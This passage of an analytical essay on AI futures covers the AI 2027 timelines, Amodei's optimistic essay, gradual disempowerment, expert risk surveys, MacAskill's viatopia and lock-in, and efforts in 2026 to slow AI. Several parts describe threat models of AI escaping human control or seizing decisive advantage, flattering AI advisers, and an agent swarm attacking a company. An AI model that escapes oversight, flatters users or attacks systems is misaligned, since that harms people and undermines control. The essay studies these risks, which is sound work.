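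If events continued at 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, the superhuman programmer due in March 2027 would arrive in about March 2028. Superintelligence, which arrives by the end of 2027 in the race ending, would come in the spring of 2029. These dates assume that the delay stretches the whole timeline evenly, which it may not, because progress in the scenario speeds up once AI does most of the research.

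The AI 2027 team's forecasts have moved in both directions since publication. At the end of 2025, their new model gave later dates. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median estimate for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. He meant a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give it up.

Like Kurzweil, the AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, but it gave itself a lower grade than he gave himself. The grade applies to the trend-based part of the scenario. Even a perfect score for 2025 would have been almost no evidence of whether a committee would vote for caution in October 2027, or of what Agent-4 would do if the committee did not.

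### Amodei's century of progress in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a much happier future in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He expects them to achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would in fifty to a hundred. They might prevent nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

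Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help with each problem, and thinks other factors often soon limit progress. Cells take time to grow, experiments need equipment, some data do not exist, and patients must consent to trials. He therefore rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days. He also leaves out uploading, because he thinks it probably wouldn't happen within the ten years he considers, even with powerful AI.

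Most of what Amodei describes would be a very good human life. A lifespan of 150 years falls far short of Bostrom's 500, though an end to most mental illness might make psychological suffering rare enough to meet another of Bostrom's conditions. Amodei avoids the problem of judging an alien kind of life because people already want nearly everything he promises.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people might lose control of the future even if AI systems never rebelled. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they depended on humans. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs spread when people sing them to one another. If machines did all this better and more cheaply, a company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not.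 Governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters, and the companies could use their money to change the laws. Although each replacement might be sensible, people would eventually be unable to reverse the process, and might not even keep the resources they needed to live.

Amodei and Kulveit's group can agree about AI's medical benefits, since AI could cure cancer in the same years that people lost their influence. They disagree about whether institutions would keep serving people whose work they no longer needed. Amodei relies on democracies keeping the lead in AI and using it well. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself, so he presents that outcome as something to fight for. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work has been one of the main reasons such fights could be won. A government facing a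 general strike has to negotiate, but it could ignore the strike if machines did the work.

Oil-rich countries are a partial test, since their governments can raise money without much help from most citizens. Norway had long been a stable democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it uses the revenue to support generous public services. Equatorial Guinea began to earn large sums from oil in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor while the president's family became very rich. This contrast suggests that Amodei's hope is most realistic where institutions are already strong when people's work loses its value. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army, so its example does not show what would happen if the government needed nobody.

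A supporter of Amodei could add that voters would have their own AI advisers. A pensioner who could not follow a new tax law might ask hers to read it and tell her whom to vote for. This would help as long as her vote still counted and she could know that the AI was working in her interest, though she would have handed over one more decision.

### How likely researchers think the extremes are

These writers' stories do not show how likely such futures are, but AI researchers have been asked for estimates. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace's team asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent probability among five kinds of long-run outcome for humanity. On average, the researchers gave 23 per cent to an extremely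 good outcome, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, and 9 per cent to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Half gave the extremely bad outcome 5 per cent or less.

The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing an outcome as bad as extinction. Many who were optimistic overall still thought disaster possible. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while forecasters with excellent records on short-term questions gave 0.38 per cent. The two groups discussed the question for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

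People who can train neural networks are not necessarily experts on what will happen to governments, and good short-term forecasters have never had to predict anything like this. Most of the answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. The surveys are therefore better evidence of what these people believed than of what will happen. They show that the people building the technology generally considered both extremes possible.

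### What a scenario can show

Someone who writes out a future step by step has to make the steps fit together. *AI 2027* had to check whether OpenBrain would own enough chips to run 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Tegmark applied the same test to the egalitarian utopia, which he took from a novel, and found that the scenario does not explain why a society with ever better machines never builds a superintelligence. A scenario that fails such a test cannot happen as described, but passing shows only that it is possible as far as anyone can tell.

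Scenarios can also show what could lead to one future rather than another. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, describes four outcomes. One superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, or politics and rivalry might prevent any single one from doing so. Many interdependent machines might form an ecosystem that nobody can stop, or machines might never get past a sub-human level. He lists six constraints that could determine which outcome occurs, including limits on machines' ability to improve their own structure, on their energy efficiency and on how fast anyone can replace physical equipment. Researchers can study such constraints before they know the outcome. For example, if new chips continue to take years to build, a sudden takeover by one machine becomes harder. The mathematical results of 2026 already count against the fourth outcome,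 at least in mathematics.

The number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Humans die out in three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios, but that doesn't make the chance of extinction one in four. He could have split the conquerors scenario into ten, one for each way of killing us, without changing the risk.

A detailed story is also always less likely than a vague one that includes it. If *A* and *B* are two events, then

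P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

The second factor can't be more than 1, so adding *B* can't raise the probability. "AI will cause a disaster" is more likely than "AI will cause a disaster in 2030 with germs". A story of ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, has only an 11 per cent chance of happening exactly as written.

People often judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group's typical answer was 0.47 per cent and the first group's was 0.14 per cent, although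 every case that fits the second description also fits the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

Something similar may have happened in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Researchers asked about AI advances causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Others gave a median of 10 per cent when asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, which is only one way it could happen. The groups were different, so chance or the respondents' habit of choosing round numbers may explain part of the gap. But mentioning the cause could easily have made the disaster seem more real.

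Amodei's essay and the slowdown ending are long stories too, so this gives an optimist no reason to dismiss the race ending. A story's general result can also be likely even if its details are probably wrong. A homeowner can be almost sure that any particular description of a break-in is wrong and still need a lock, because a burglar could get in a thousand different ways.

Stories about AI's future affect policy even when no one has estimated how likely they are. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares three of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute portrays AI as a threat to human survival and wants governments to halt or strictly limit it. The investor Marc Andreessen expects intelligence and energy to increase each other until everyone has plenty, provided regulators don't interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of present AI systems, treats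 AI as something people can reshape or refuse. Each policy makes sense within its own story, so people who argue only about the policies may never discuss the premises they disagree on.

In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) expect that accelerating change will most probably not lead to any of the utopian or dystopian scenarios people project, although they think we can study its direction. They then describe a future in which humans, machines and perhaps augmented dolphins live by many different worldviews and form loose, temporary coalitions instead of states. They think this future is very probable if humanity avoids disaster and achieves abundance. They give reasons for expecting more variety, but variety could take many other forms, including permanent states that merely tolerate one another.

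People can learn from a detailed scenario without expecting it to come true. Hotel staff who rehearse for a 2 a.m. kitchen fire will probably never face that fire, but they may discover during the rehearsal that the back door is locked.

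## MacAskill's proposal to plan without knowing the destination

People do not agree on what a good posthuman future would be. William MacAskill, a moral philosopher who helped to found the effective altruism movement, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, that he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. He thinks we can still plan for one by building a society that is in a good position to find out what it would be. This requires some foresight because, as Bostrom pointed out in 1998, nobody would have a reason to try to steer the future if it were totally unpredictable.

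### A stopping place on the way

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord first proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and people would debate what kind of society would be best. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, MacAskill now treats it as one version of a broader idea. A *viatopia* is "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life but will have more choices if she stays at school.

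MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls to describe what such a society would need. Rawls described *primary goods*, such as health and freedom of thought, which a rational person wants whatever else she wants. MacAskill suggests that the equivalents for a society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and to avoid war. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. Many different futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to rethink their values, better arguments should tend to win, and the institutions that protect all this should be hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

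MacAskill objects to designing a utopia, which means deciding what the final society should be like and trying to build it. He argues that most past utopias now look dreadful, and he expects our descendants to feel the same about ours. In *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) he treats the value of a future as a product of several factors, so one serious mistake can ruin it. A society that scored perfectly on four factors but only a tenth on the fifth would have a tenth of its potential value. A rich, free and peaceful civilization might lose most of its value if its wealth came from billions of digital workers whose suffering nobody had noticed.

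MacAskill also rejects the opposite approach, which Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the writer Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". Its supporters solve the most urgent problems one at a time, without any picture of where society should end up. He doubts that this will work if superintelligence brings many enormous problems at once and people have to decide which matter most. In practice the two approaches would often overlap, since a piecemeal reformer wants abundance and peace too. They differ on problems that are not urgent yet. For example, the lack of a rule about who may settle other stars harms nobody today, so a piecemeal reformer would leave the question for later.

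One problem with MacAskill's definition is that a society could be on track for an excellent future by luck. If a dictator happened to have very good values and imposed them forever, his country would count as a viatopia, even though it would fail most of the conditions on the list. A free and thoughtful society might meet every condition and still choose badly. The list is therefore the real proposal, and it rests on a guess that societies that meet its conditions usually choose well. Some items also don't help with every goal, since advanced technology is no use to people whose ideal is a world without it.

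### Two futures of unknown value

Suppose a society has to choose between a posthuman future in which everyone moves into computers and one in which people keep biological bodies that last a thousand years. Nobody knows how good either would be. Each is equally likely to be excellent (worth 100 points) or worthless, independently of the other. The choice can't be reversed.

Committing to either future now is worth 50 points on average. If people wait until they know what both are worth, they get nothing only when both are worthless, which happens one time in four. Waiting is therefore worth 75 points on average, and the extra 25 are the *option value* of leaving the decision open.

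Waiting may go wrong, however. Let *q* be the chance of a disaster before anyone can choose, such as extinction or a coup by people who impose a third, worthless future. Let *p* be the chance that reflection picks out the excellent future when only one of the two is excellent. The value of waiting is then

(1 − *q*) × (25 + 50*p*)

| *p* | *q* | Value of waiting | Value of committing now |
|---|---|---|---|
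| 100% | 0% | 75 | 50 |
| 100% | 20% | 60 | 50 |
| 100% | 40% | 45 | 50 |
| 80% | 0% | 65 | 50 |
| 80% | 25% | 49 | 50 |
| 50% | 0% | 50 | 50 |

Even with perfect reflection, committing is better than waiting if the risk of disaster is above one in three, or if life during the delay is worse by more than 25 points. People who already have a strong favourite gain little by waiting. If they were 90 per cent sure that life in computers would be excellent, committing would be worth 90 points and waiting 95, so a disaster risk of about 5 per cent would cancel the advantage of waiting.

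The case for waiting also depends on the choice being permanent. If people could leave the computers again, they could try them at once and switch if the result was worthless. They would get the full 75 points without delay. Option value therefore matters most when there is a risk of *lock-in*, an early choice or event that fixes the values or institutions of the far future.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how AI could make lock-in easier. Dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who may desert them, but an army of machines could stay loyal for as long as somebody maintained it. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy a text without changing it, and a regime could copy its AI officials the same way.

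The last row of the table is the most troubling for MacAskill's proposal, because people deciding about posthuman lives may learn nothing useful by reflecting. If L. A. Paul is right, discussion can't tell us what it is like to have a posthuman emotion. Roden thinks people will see the dangers only when they are close to creating posthumans. A period of reflection would probably have to include reversible experiments on volunteers. Discussion would still help with questions that don't depend on what an experience is like, such as whether uploads should have votes.

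### What cannot wait for superintelligent advice

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some problems, but not all, can be left to superintelligent AI once it is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, for example, there is little point in hiring more chemists now to search for drugs by hand. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also think it more likely than not that AI will eventually compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and people's thinking would not speed up to match. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. They compare such a decade to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

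Some problems would arrive before the superintelligence that could help with them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a government, and the group would then control the more capable AI that came later. Other problems take years to prepare for, because countries negotiate treaties slowly and politicians serve fixed terms. The politicians in office when superintelligence arrives may have been elected before most voters had heard of it.

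Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever of them does will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They say a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of having everything.

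Suppose, for example, that the value of a share is the square root of its size, so that a quarter of everything is half as good as all of it. A country with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything values that gamble at 0.2 and a guaranteed fifth at √0.2, or about 0.45. Its rival, with an 80 per cent chance, values the gamble at 0.8 and a guaranteed four-fifths at about 0.89. Both therefore gain by agreeing beforehand to share. Once the rival has won, it has everything, worth 1, and would lose by giving away a fifth.

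The two countries can reach a deal even if they disagree about the odds. On the same assumption, the smallest share a country will accept is the square of its estimated chance of winning. If one country thinks it has an 80 per cent chance and the other thinks it has 50, they will demand at least 64 and 25 per cent, which leaves 11 per cent to bargain over. If they estimate their chances at 90 and 60 per cent, they will demand at least 81 and 36 per cent, and no deal is possible. Overconfidence could therefore rule out a deal long before either country wins.

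The winner might also break the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, but suggest that AI could help, for example if both countries built automated armies that verifiably could not break the treaty. That technology would have to be ready before one side had won, so there may be no point at which both sides still want a deal and can already enforce it.

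MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal for space looks easier. They want an international agreement that, at least for a time, nobody will send probes to settle other stars without wide approval. Whoever reaches a star first may be able to defend it indefinitely, so a race could decide who owns most of the universe before anyone had thought about how to share it. Nobody can launch such probes yet, so a country would give up very little by signing. They expect countries to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and the last important one has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

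### Doubts about long-run effects

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we have almost no idea what our actions will lead to in the long run. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman whose descendants, some two thousand years later, include Adolf Hitler. If small acts can matter this much, trying to improve the far future may seem hopeless.

Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that many unforeseeable effects cancel out when we decide what to do. If you help an old man across the road, you will slightly change who meets whom and so which children are born. But you have no more reason to expect a tyrant among them than a great doctor. She found it much harder to deal with cases where we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no idea how to weigh them.

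Slowing AI, for example, might give researchers time to make the systems safe, or it might let a less careful government take the lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that *speeding up* some AI research now could slow the most dangerous period, because it would leave less room for sudden improvements in software. The aim gives little guidance if people who share it can recommend both speeding up and slowing down.

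MacAskill can reply that we know more about permanent changes than about ordinary ones. The consequences of sparing a stranger soon become impossible to trace among millions of other causes, but if humanity dies out in 2040, we can be sure there will be no people in 2140. The same is roughly true of a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. This is a good reason to prevent extinction and lock-in where people know how, but a much weaker reason to adopt policies whose effect on either is unclear.

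It also doesn't show how to make a surviving civilization better. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* quotes a calculation in which the future, if we survive, will achieve only 10 per cent of its possible value. Raising this to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all risk of not surviving. The figures imply a 20 per cent risk, since 0.8 × 12.5 equals 10. MacAskill concedes that how to bring about such an improvement is far less clear, and considers this the strongest argument against his approach.

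### The people who would die waiting

About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose that AI would save all of them as soon as it was powerful enough, which is more than even Amodei claims. A one-year delay would then lower the average person's chance of a much longer life by 0.75 percentage points. She would still gain from the delay if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than that.

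Few people are close to the average. An American woman of ninety has about a one in seven chance of dying within a year, so the delay would be worthwhile for her only if it reduced the danger by about 14 percentage points. For her ten-year-old great-granddaughter, a reduction of about a hundredth of a percentage point would be enough. The two could therefore disagree about the delay even if they agreed on the facts.

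Bostrom argued in 2003 that the gain from safety is far greater if we count everyone who might live in the future. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. People who think that failing to create someone doesn't harm that person will reject this calculation, and the ninety-year-old may feel that it ignores her.

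Amodei (2026) knows from his own family that delay can do harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He wants the most powerful models to gain capabilities more slowly, without a halt to technical progress. Researchers could still use existing models to look for treatments, which would reduce the harm from delay but not remove it if the best treatments needed better models.

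### Holding the pause and choosing the judges

A long reflection resembles the deliberately chosen plateau that Bostrom considered, except that people would intend to end it. It would be just as hard to enforce. Hanson has objected that enforcing it would take something like a world government, which might not give up its power afterwards. If it didn't, the reflection would have caused the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

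Two of MacAskill's conditions conflict. He wants many futures to stay open, but he also wants stable institutions that nobody can easily overturn. Existing constitutions offer a partial answer. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, but German voters can still replace their government and change nearly every other law. A viatopia could similarly protect people's ability to change course and leave the rest open, though this would not reassure someone who thought democracy itself was the mistake.

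It is also unclear who would decide which arguments were better. A committee of philosophers would have its own prejudices, and a vote would exclude beings who did not yet exist. The campaign against slavery is an encouraging precedent for a society without official judges, because slaves, preachers, writers and voters changed most people's minds over several generations. However, many slave owners gave way only after slaves rebelled and armies fought.

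AI might corrupt such a debate as well as help it. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss the possibility that a religious believer might alter his own brain so that no argument could change his mind. They also worry about AI advisers that flatter their users. They want developers to set standards now for the character of these advisers, so that an adviser would question a politician's views instead of confirming them. This would give developers a great deal of influence over the reflection before it began.

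### Attempts to buy time in 2026

Several attempts in 2026 to slow AI show how hard it is to organize even a short delay. The companies behind them mostly wanted time to make their systems safe, which is only one of the conditions for a viatopia. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Scientific American reports that the company suggested a worldwide arrangement to slow or pause development, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading companies would have to take part and show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

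Amodei made a more definite proposal in September, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. He thinks a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argues that even "an extra year or two" now could greatly reduce the danger. He also wants the public to have more time to discuss how society should use AI, which is closer to MacAskill's purpose. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, at what it later called a "real competitive cost".

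In November METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Anthropic had invited the researchers in but removed much of the detail before publication, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

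On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which still calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let regulators block dangerous models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

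Six weeks is between 6 and 12 per cent of the year or two he had asked for. If METR is right, Anthropic now makes in about six months the progress that used to take it a year, and a six-week delay would stretch that to about seven and a half months. Even this may overstate the effect, because smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. It still accepts that the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

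Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it went too far beyond human understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew, so human enhancement would justify more powerful machines. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

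By early December the calls had led to some short delays, outside evaluators working inside Anthropic, and a voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies. Amodei describes his proposed law as an early outline. Altman says society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. But Diario TI points out that OpenAI's plan gives governments no particular role and omits where the first limit would be and who would check that companies complied.
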